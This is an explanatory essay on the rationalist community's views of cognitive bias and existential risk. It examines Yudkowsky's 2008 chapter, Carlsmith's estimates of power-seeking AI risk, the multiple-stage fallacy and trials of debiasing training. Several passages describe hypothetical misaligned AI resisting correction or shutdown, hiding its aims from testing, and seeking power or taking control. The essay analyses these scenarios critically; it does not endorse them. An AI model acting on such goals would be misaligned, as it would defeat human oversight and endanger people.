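# Critiques of the rationalist community's views on existential risk and cognitive bias

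## What rationalists believe about bias, decisions and extinction

The rationalist community formed around a handful of blogs in the late 2000s. Its members hold that human judgment goes wrong in predictable ways, that probability theory offers a remedy, and that advanced artificial intelligence may cause human extinction. The name is a little misleading, because members want beliefs to be based on evidence, while Descartes and Leibniz, the philosophers usually called rationalists, thought that reason could establish truths about the world without experience.

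### The blogs and the institute

The worry about AI came before the blogs. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, helped create the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Timeline of the rationality community* dates this to July, five months after the first message on SL4. This mailing list covered superintelligent AI, threats to humanity's survival and transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits).

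In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose theme, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, was "how to move one's beliefs closer to reality" despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky's long series of posts there became known as the Sequences. In 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a forum where readers could write their own posts. The site still offers the Sequences to newcomers as its core text. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on large-scale risks, backed LessWrong in its early years, though it did not necessarily endorse anything on the site, according to an old LessWrong About page.

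According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky wanted to create a self-sustaining culture that would let him concentrate on AI safety research and would keep supplying new researchers to train. He already believed that AI endangered humanity, and he taught people to think clearly partly so that some of them would work on that danger. This doesn't make the belief false, but it makes agreement among the people he taught weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

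The other central writer is Scott Alexander, the pen name of a psychiatrist who contributed to LessWrong from its early days. He launched his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. LessWrong itself was so quiet in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared it dead, but a new team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017. The Center for Applied Rationality runs workshops on the community's methods, and MIRI has continued its research and advocacy on AI. Technology founders, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have supported rationalist figures and organisations, which is one reason the community's opinions reach well beyond its blogs.

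Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. *Read the Sequences*, a post on its forum, describes heavy overlap between the two groups but also some friction, since newcomers to effective altruism sometimes dismiss the rationalist material as weird. Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's users on and off since 2009, according to the site's *Surveys* index, and the 2024 census is consistent with this description. In it, 26 per cent of respondents said they were members of the effective altruism community, 31 per cent answered "sorta" and 43 per cent answered no. The census had only 279 respondents, all self-selected. About 92 per cent were male at birth, half were between 25 and 37 years old, and well over half worked or studied in computing.

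### Bias, credence and expected value

EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists the community's interests as Bayesian epistemology, cognitive bias and existential risk. Rationalists reason from each of these topics to the next, though the connections aren't obvious from the list alone.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated norm, such as the laws of probability. Random errors tend to cancel out across many judgments, but a bias pushes most people the same way. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced many biases to heuristics, mental shortcuts that are usually good enough but can mislead.

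The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. This is an error because two things can't both happen more often than either one does. The 2024 LessWrong census tested its respondents for the fallacy by splitting them at random. One group gave separate probabilities for forecasts about Donald Trump's tariffs and about cuts by his Department of Government Efficiency, averaging 36 per cent for the tariffs and 23 per cent for the cuts. The other group gave a single probability for both coming true and averaged 26 per cent, which is higher than the first group's figure for the cuts alone. With about a hundred people in each group, the gap could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show whether the community has this bias.

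Researchers have since failed to reproduce some of the psychology findings that excited early rationalist bloggers, such as the finding that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Rationalists mostly gave up on these and kept the older, less surprising claims that people favour their friends, reject ideas for sounding strange, and underestimate how long their own projects will take.

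The proposed remedy begins with credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. Someone who says there is a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war this century is describing her own uncertainty, not a frequency, since nobody can rerun the century and count the wars. Her accuracy can still be measured over many forecasts. If she is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10 per cent chance will happen.

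Bayes' rule gives the way to change a credence when evidence arrives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H), called the prior, is the credence in H before seeing E. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing E whether or not H is true. The result, P(H | E), is the credence a person should have in H after seeing E.

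For choices, rationalists turn to expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a stranger offers a bet on two coins. He pays $10 if both land heads and collects $1 otherwise. With fair coins, the chance of two heads is one in four, so the expected value is 0.25 × $10 − 0.75 × $1 = $1.75. The bet is worth taking, even though the bettor will probably lose.

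Now suppose the stranger might be cheating. Before seeing any tosses, the player has a 10 per cent credence that both coins always land tails. She asks for a practice toss and gets two tails. Rigged coins would produce that result every time and fair coins a quarter of the time, so by Bayes' rule her credence that the coins are rigged rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 31 per cent. Her chance of winning drops to about 17 per cent and the expected value to 90 cents, so she should still play. If a second practice toss also gives two tails, her credence that the coins are rigged rises to 64 per cent, the expected value falls to minus one cent, and she should decline the bet.

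The outcome of this example depends on her prior of 10 per cent. A more trusting player would have kept betting after the second toss. When evidence is plentiful, people with different priors tend to reach similar conclusions, because the evidence outweighs their priors. There is very little such evidence about human extinction.

### From expected value to extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Expected value makes such risks loom large even when they are improbable. About eight billion people are alive. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all of them amounts to eight million deaths in expectation, so a project that removed that chance would be worth as much, on this way of counting, as one that was certain to save eight million lives. (What matters for the choice is how far a project *lowers* the probability.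 A huge risk that nobody can do anything about gives no reason to spend money on it.)

Many rationalists and effective altruists also count the people who would have lived later. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If humanity could last for millions of years, extinction would mean the loss of far more than eight billion lives, and even a tiny reduction in its probability might outweigh almost any other good. But the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on counting future people, because anyone who thinks the danger is large and near has enough reason to worry about those already alive.

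From the early 2000s, Yudkowsky developed the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It starts from the possibility of superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Many different goals are compatible with that behaviour in training, so the system might end up pursuing one that nobody intended.

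The argument that most unintended goals would be dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as power. An AI system built to cure diseases and one built to prove theorems would both get further with more computers and more money, and neither could finish its task if somebody switched it off. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and if it were much more capable than its makers, it would probably succeed. It could kill people without hating them, by putting the land, energy and materials they depend on to some other use. Such a failure might kill everyone, so engineers could not count on learning from it as they normally do.

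Most people find the conclusion absurd, and rationalists answer that a feeling of absurdity is poor evidence about events with no precedent. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky argued more generally that familiar biases lead people to misjudge global catastrophes. On this view, the calculation shows that the danger deserves attention, and psychology explains why it gets so little. That explanation depends on the calculation being right, because if the danger were negligible, people who ignored it would not be biased.

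### How far members disagree

The method doesn't determine the answer, and members of the community have reached very different ones. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques. Hanson has disputed Yudkowsky's view since 2008, when he argued in a long debate on Overcoming Bias that progress in AI would come from many competing projects and that no single system was likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

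Estimates vary just as widely among the wider membership. Respondents to the 2023 LessWrong census estimated the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe, from any cause, that killed more than nine in ten people. The median of 493 answers was 65 per cent, and the middle half ran from 30 to 80. Some of that spread may come from misreading, since the question's heading suggested its opposite. But after the organiser fixed the question for 2024, the median risk was 30 per cent and the middle half still ran from 10 to 65. Specialists don't agree much more closely. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting for leaders in existential-risk work gave their probabilities of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and the answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25. The range is more informative than the median, which is a poor guide to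 what a neutral panel would think because most of these people had made the subject their career.

Estimates of the risk of disaster from AI vary widely partly because modest disagreements about each step compound. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, an essay on the EA Forum, works through eleven claims leading to disaster. If disaster required all eleven, someone who gave each claim 90 per cent, granting the ones before it, would reach 31 per cent overall, while someone who gave each 70 per cent would reach 2 per cent. Defenders of high estimates reply that there are several routes to disaster, so it could happen even if one claim is false. The essay's estimate also depends heavily on method. The writer's own reading of the arguments gives 42.22 per cent, which is then adjusted down to 17.42. The writer previously used a different kind of adjustment, which cut the risk by more than a factor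 of ten, but now considers it a mistake. Dropping it accounts for most of the rise in the final figure, and new evidence about AI accounts for a smaller part.

### What the critics dispute

Some critics say that multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical value is a bad way to make decisions, however accurate the two numbers are. Rationalists know this problem well. In 2007 Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for a case in which a stranger demands a small sum and threatens a harm so vast that, by this formula, one should pay even while thinking he is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky doesn't consider AI risk a Pascal's mugging, because he doesn't think its probability is small.

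Other critics accept the formula but distrust its inputs. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. Neither human extinction nor the arrival of superintelligence has an obvious reference class. If a credence of 17 per cent could as easily have been 2 or 40, any result calculated from it is just as uncertain, and its apparent precision may mislead more than an admission of ignorance would.

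Other critics say the community is badly placed to judge. LessWrong's own page of criticisms lists the frequent charge that the movement is a cult led by Yudkowsky, and says that some people dislike his confidence in work done outside mainstream academia. Critics also point to the community's narrow membership and sources of funding. These criticisms can't show that an argument is invalid, but few outsiders have the time or training to check every step of the case that AI could cause extinction, and those who can't must decide how far to trust the people making it.

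AI experts work on different problems and have judged the rationalists differently, so their expertise doesn't settle the matter. Researchers in AI alignment study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study discrimination and other harms that automated systems cause now, for example when banks use them to decide who gets a loan.

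## Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on bias in judging global risks

Yudkowsky combined the community's interests in bias and extinction in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of academic essays edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) went through about ten findings from psychology and considered how each might distort estimates of the chance of a global disaster. His draft (2006) dates from August of that year, three months before he began writing for Overcoming Bias.

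Most of the experiments Yudkowsky describes concern everyday matters such as floods, insurance and polluted lakes. The inference that the same biases affect judgments about extinction is his own, and most of the later argument is about it.

### Why people might overlook extinction

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something else, like news coverage, makes an event memorable. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky cites, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about sixteen times as many. Researchers later found that such errors closely tracked how often two newspapers reported each kind of death. People who live on flood plains also tend to treat the worst recent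 flood as the worst that can happen, and refuse insurance even at heavily subsidised prices.

Yudkowsky suggests that people underestimate the probability of human extinction because no one remembers one happening. He is right that this lack of memory proves little, since nobody would be left to remember an extinction. Humanity's long survival is evidence that natural disasters of that size are not frequent, but it is little evidence about the risk from new technologies.

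Scope neglect affects the other half of the expected-value calculation, the size of the loss. People's concern barely grows with the number of victims. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups were told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds drowned each year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold difference in birds made almost no difference to the money, even allowing for limited household budgets. The usual explanation is that people picture one oil-soaked bird and respond to that picture, whatever the number.

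Even when human lives are at stake, people's concern grows much more slowly than the risk. In one study, people offered only four times as much for safer drinking water when the researchers made the risk of death 600 times greater. Yudkowsky concludes that going from ten million deaths to a hundred million adds little more than "one more zero on paper". If so, extinction will feel only slightly worse than a very large war.

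In the best-known test of the conjunction fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky described a woman called Linda to 88 undergraduates as 31, outspoken, very bright and concerned about social justice, and asked them to rank statements about her by probability. Of the students, 89 per cent thought it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputes that this is an error, and the students may have read "bank teller" as meaning one who isn't a feminist. Yudkowsky answers with an experiment that leaves less room for misreading. Students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About two-thirds preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence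 contains the shorter one and so can't be more likely.

Most stories of disaster are detailed, so the conjunction fallacy should make them seem too likely, and it isn't obvious why it would lead people to neglect extinction. Yudkowsky replies that reassuring stories are detailed too. Someone who says that nanotechnology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first, and will prevent its spread until a perfect defence exists, is relying on every part of that plan to work. He adds that humanity could die out in many different ways, and that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. For seven independent dangers of 10 per cent each, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent.

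People are also overconfident. In one experiment they answered factual questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces, by giving ranges they were 98 per cent sure were right. About 20 of the 1,000 true answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Experts can be just as overconfident. Seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay under it failed, and each gave a range they thought had an even chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it.

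Yudkowsky distrusts experts who dismiss a disaster as a one-in-a-million event. Unless they have actuarial data or a precise, well-tested model, he expects them to be wrong about one time in twenty. He also criticizes his own earlier forecast, which gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. By the time he wrote the chapter, he considered this forecast "complete gibberish".

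### How people judge extinction when asked

None of these experiments asked people about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber did so in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because extinction also ends humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

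Most of the public did disagree. The researchers then varied the question to find out why. Some participants read about zebras instead of people, or about a catastrophe that sterilised people without killing them. Others read a reminder that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction and go on to a long future, or a description of that future as free of war and far happier than the present. The table gives the percentage in each group who judged the step to extinction the greater one.

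| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and forget the long term. Reminding participants of the long term roughly doubled the share who thought extinction uniquely bad, but it also hinted at what the researchers were looking for. Even with the reminder, about half the British participants and most of the Americans did not think extinction uniquely bad.

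That answer is arithmetically correct if only people alive now count. In a world of eight billion, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people takes 6.4 billion lives, and extinction would take another 1.6 billion, so the first loss is four times as great. The result therefore isn't scope neglect. Most participants left out the people who would have lived later, and whether that is an error depends on how much those people matter, which psychology can't determine.

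The final column of the table is also hard to interpret. The researchers recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups on existential risk, and only 28 of them answered the plain question about the two differences. Their view of extinction may have drawn them to the cause, or they may have learned it from the community.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) also asked about probability in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median estimate for extinction this century was 5 per cent among 185 Americans and 15 per cent among 143 Chinese participants, while specialists in extinction risk gave a median of 6 per cent in another survey. If people underestimate extinction because they can't remember one, these figures should have been low, so this is evidence against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's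 claim about availability, though not strong evidence. In an older survey that asked people *when* humanity would die out, only 3 per cent chose a date within the next hundred years, so the wording may matter a lot.

Coleman and colleagues found that Americans ranked preventing human extinction below improving healthcare, education, and law and order, and reducing poverty and homelessness. The median American said the risk would have to reach 30 per cent this century to become society's highest priority. To a rationalist this looks like neglect of the stakes, so the researchers tried teaching people to calculate expected value. The lesson took 10 to 15 minutes, and most participants solved the practice problems correctly, but it had no effect on how they ranked extinction against other problems. People who took the lesson gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the probability of extinction,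 compared with 12 per cent among those who hadn't. The researchers can't say whether participants failed to apply the method or simply cared more about people who are suffering now.

### The same biases in reverse

A sceptic can use Yudkowsky's list of biases to reach the opposite conclusion. Millions of people have seen an AI catastrophe in films, although nobody has lived through one. If vivid examples make events seem likely, as the availability bias implies, people may overestimate this danger more than any other. Yudkowsky saw this problem and complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, a mistake he called generalising from fictional evidence. But he also thought films could make people complacent, because somebody in them usually saves the world. He cites no experiment that measures which effect is larger, so readers can't tell from availability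 alone whether to raise or lower an estimate.

The conjunction fallacy is a more serious problem for the rationalists. Their argument about extinction risk has several steps, and some rationalists have turned it into detailed stories such as *AI 2027*, a scenario for the arrival of superintelligence. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, even though it makes the story easier to believe. One way to guard against this is to write down the steps, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities.

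Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He gives each premise in his argument a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
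| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

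The two lowest figures account for most of the reduction in the final estimate. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40 per cent because he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems and developers to have good reasons not to release them, unless the systems hid their aims. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from humanity losing control for good.

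He warned readers not to take the total too seriously. His low-end and high-end figures for each premise gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already believed in the danger.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, though he left the six original figures in the text. It doesn't take much to produce a change of that size. In 2021 he doubted, among other things, whether systems that make their own plans would be very useful. Five years later, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) began from the "rapid proliferation" of AI agents, systems that act on their own. Someone who now considers the first two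 premises certain and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures gets 9.9 per cent.

If Carlsmith's figures are roughly right, sceptics have a good objection to people who think disaster is nearly certain. But a 5 or 10 per cent chance of humanity permanently losing control is still enormous, so the calculation is no reason to ignore the subject.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some rationalists think the calculation rests on a well-known error. One reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the EA Forum post about Carlsmith's work, thought 5 per cent was far too low and guessed that the "multiple-stage fallacy" was the cause. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, also considered the figure "much too low".

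In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50 per cent chance, for an overall chance of about 2 per cent. By the following March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 per cent.

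Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people don't fully imagine what it would mean for the early stages to have happened. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so he is more likely to pass the rest. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in the right way, but he may not have adjusted them enough. If developers have released dangerous systems despite every warning, people might well handle the later stages badly too. Raising the fourth premise from 65 to 80 per cent and the fifth from 40 to 60 brings the overall probability to 9.5 per cent.

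Corrections like this matter, but they don't necessarily overturn a forecast. If Silver had used 74 per cent for the last two stages combined and kept 50 per cent for each of the other four, he would have given Trump about 4.6 per cent. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the same argument, grants that a low figure in August 2015 may have been reasonable. It objects to what Silver's numbers implied about Trump's chances once he had passed four stages.

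Yudkowsky also argues that people avoid giving extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. If readers give each of six steps an 80 per cent chance, the event has a 26 per cent chance. If a sceptic splits every step in two and readers still say 80 per cent each time, the estimate for the same event falls to 7 per cent. To be consistent, they would have to say about 89 per cent for each smaller step.

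Carlsmith tried to check for this by compressing his argument into three premises. He gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiplied to about 5 per cent. He admitted that this was a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. But Soares gave much the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, and got about 77. That gap reflects the two men's disagreement about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe and what happens if developers fail, not the number of stages.

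Multiplying probabilities is also valid when an event actually requires several things. Carlsmith points out that a single overall guess can hide those requirements. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in a forecasting tournament who remembered the best forecasters using the method all the time. Both that recollection and Yudkowsky's case against Silver are only anecdotes.

### Several routes to disaster

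A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts this and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He leaves out disasters in which people use AI to do harm.

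Luuk cites other researchers, Barrett and Baum in 2016 and Sotala in 2018, whose analyses centre on the alternative routes to an AI catastrophe. Engineers draw this kind of analysis as a fault tree. They start with a failure and work back to its possible causes, joining them with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where one is enough.

If there are three independent routes to disaster and each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. With ten routes it is about 40 per cent. But routes to an AI disaster probably aren't independent, since many of the same conditions would make all of them more likely. If the three routes always occurred together, the total would still be 5 per cent. And if every route needs the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, the total can't exceed the 65 per cent he gives that premise, however many routes there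 are.

Most realistic arguments contain both "and" and "or". Luuk's model, for example, covers a superintelligent system that takes control within days or weeks. The system must know enough to do this from the start *or* learn it quickly, *and* it must then use that knowledge to gain control over the world and misuse that control. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it already knows enough and, if it doesn't, a 20 per cent chance that it learns quickly, the chance that it has the knowledge in time is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 per cent. The second route makes that step more likely, but the other steps still lower the total probability. Luuk doubts that fast learning is possible where a system needs physical experiments, because greater intelligence doesn't make each experiment run faster.

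Soares reverses this argument, saying that survival requires many things to go right. If there are six conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of disaster is 26 per cent if disaster requires all six and 74 per cent if survival does. Choosing between these models requires knowing something about AI, such as whether people can notice a failure and fix it. If they can, one successful correction may be enough to save them, but if the first serious failure leaves no chance for correction, they have to get everything right beforehand.

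### Accusations of bias

Yudkowsky expected readers to misuse his chapter. He cites a study of political arguments in which people who knew more about politics were more prone to bias, because they could draw on more knowledge to argue against evidence they disliked. He argues that people who learn a list of biases and apply it only to their opponents will get worse at changing their own minds. He advises critics to look for factual errors first: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

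LessWrong's page *Heuristics & Biases* repeats the warning that knowing about biases can hurt people. It also lists several posts from a series on biases in judging extinction risk from AI, most of which have negative scores. Readers may have disliked the writing more than the idea, but the scores suggest that listing biases wasn't enough to win their approval.

Yudkowsky hasn't always followed his own advice. He ended his post on the multiple-stage fallacy by calling an estimate by Jeff Kaufman an "egregious" example. Kaufman had multiplied many probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would succeed. Several commenters objected that Yudkowsky hadn't shown where the estimate went wrong. One said the word "fallacy" made it easy to dismiss such a calculation just by labeling it.

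An accusation of bias is justified when a person's own probability estimates conflict. Someone who thinks a robot uprising in 2040 is more likely than a robot uprising at any time has made a mistake, whatever the facts about robots. But the conflict doesn't show which of the two estimates they should change. Researchers can use logic to identify the wrong answer in the Linda and coloured die problems, but nobody has a comparable standard for the probability that AI will destroy humanity.

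The chapter's advice on overconfidence is the most useful, because it applies to both sides. Under Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million would raise the estimate to about 5 per cent, and someone just as sure that extinction is coming would lower it to about 95 per cent. Both would be more modest but would still disagree enormously. To get any closer, they would have to discuss whether developers can detect a dangerous system before releasing it, and whether people could regain control afterwards.

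## The Center for Applied Rationality and whether training reduces bias

Yudkowsky warned that learning about biases could make people worse at changing their own minds. If he was right, the community needed a better way to teach than a reading list. In 2012 Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley, California, as an offshoot of MIRI. CFAR held about 60 workshops up to early 2020 and began offering a revised programme in 2025.

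### What the workshops taught

The standard workshop lasted four days and covered habits and motivation as well as judgment. Instructors told participants who noticed an important problem to spend five timed minutes trying to solve it. They taught people to ask what might go wrong before starting a project, and to tie an intended action to a cue ("when I sit down at my desk, I will write for ten minutes before opening my email"). They also treated emotions as a source of information, contrary to the popular view that rationalists suppress them. Most participants practised on problems from their own work.

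CFAR hoped its graduates would go on to solve important problems, and in 2016 it announced that it would focus on people trying to reduce existential risk from AI. But a course can make people happier and more productive without making their estimates more accurate.

### What participants reported a year later

A CFAR staff member wrote the organization's main study of its own results, *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015). The study surveyed participants about a week before a workshop and again about a year afterwards. Of the 196 who completed the first survey, 135 took the second. Their average age was 27.

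Keys reports each change as an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. An effect of 0.3 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile.

| Measure | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
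| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| A reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's own flaws and plans | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly, when chance alone would produce about one. But nearly all of them relied on participants' self-reports. The survey included only four tests of reasoning. To prevent practice from affecting the results, Keys gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This made the groups so small that he couldn't detect three of the biases, let alone a reduction in them.

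The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, though it is tempting to say that nobody can tell because Anne might be married or unmarried. If she is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop, 34 per cent got this right, compared with 43 per cent afterwards. With about sixty people in each group, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 26.

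The study also had no control group, because CFAR thought it too expensive to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year, so participants might have improved without attending. Keys points out that people in their twenties don't usually get happier from year to year, and that their conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year. Participants who answered after fifteen months also hadn't gained more than those who answered after six, as they should have if they had been improving steadily.

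That check doesn't rule out a quick rebound. People may sign up for a self-improvement workshop when their lives feel stuck, and many would feel better within six months whatever they did. Keys's main evidence against this was a poll of five CFAR staff, who guessed on average that people arrived at a slightly high point in their lives. He has better evidence that the missing respondents didn't distort the result. Extra reminders raised the response rate for the last two workshops to 88 per cent, and those participants improved by the same amount on average as the whole sample.

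Keys is most doubtful about the answers that the workshop taught people to regard as good, such as saying that they plan for obstacles. CFAR also ran a small randomised trial in 2012, with about 50 people. Those who attended became more emotionally stable and more confident that they could handle problems, but these results also came from surveys. The workshops probably helped some people, but there is almost no evidence on whether they reduced bias.

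### Trials of other training

Researchers outside the community have tested bias training more directly. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a detective computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video. Both explained three biases and how to avoid them, but only the game led players to commit the biases and then gave them feedback on their own mistakes. One experiment included confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, and another included anchoring, relying too heavily on the first number one sees. Over 230 people completed the laboratory part of each experiment, and about four in five of them took another test two or three months later.

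In the two experiments, the game reduced bias scores by 46 and 32 per cent immediately, and they were still 35 and 24 per cent lower at the later test. The video reduced them by 19 and 26 per cent at first and by about 20 per cent later. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times, but that can't explain why the game did better than the video. Right after the training, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising and naming biases, although they committed more of them. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry about lists, because knowing the name of a bias and avoiding it are partly separate skills.

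People in a laboratory know they are being tested and may be more careful there than they are at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tried to avoid this problem with 290 graduate business students in Paris. The students played the game and, in a separate course, worked on a case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race on a cold day. Anyone who compared two graphs could see that the engine was almost certain to fail, but a student who looked at only one could easily miss it. Nobody told the students that the game and the case were connected.

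*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* found that 72 per cent of students who hadn't yet played the training game made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 59 per cent, still a majority, of those who had. That is a proportional fall of 19 per cent, as the journal's abstract states, although the full article prints 29.

The groups weren't random, because students picked their own training dates. The trained students also scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking, which could be a result of the training or a sign that more careful people signed up early. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and for grades, and the difference remained. It was larger among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after doing the case, and these two groups should have been the most alike. A problem that is harder to resolve is that the study used only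 one decision, and the cautious choice was the right one, so training that simply made people more timid would have produced the same result. The researchers found that trained students were less confident and that this didn't explain their choices, but a second case in which racing was the right choice would have been a better check.

The best evidence for training comes from forecasting. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, recruited over two thousand volunteers for a contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers estimated the probabilities of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a 45-minute probability course that taught them to start from a reference class, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

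They measured accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − o))²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake worsens a forecaster's score far more than a confident success improves it.

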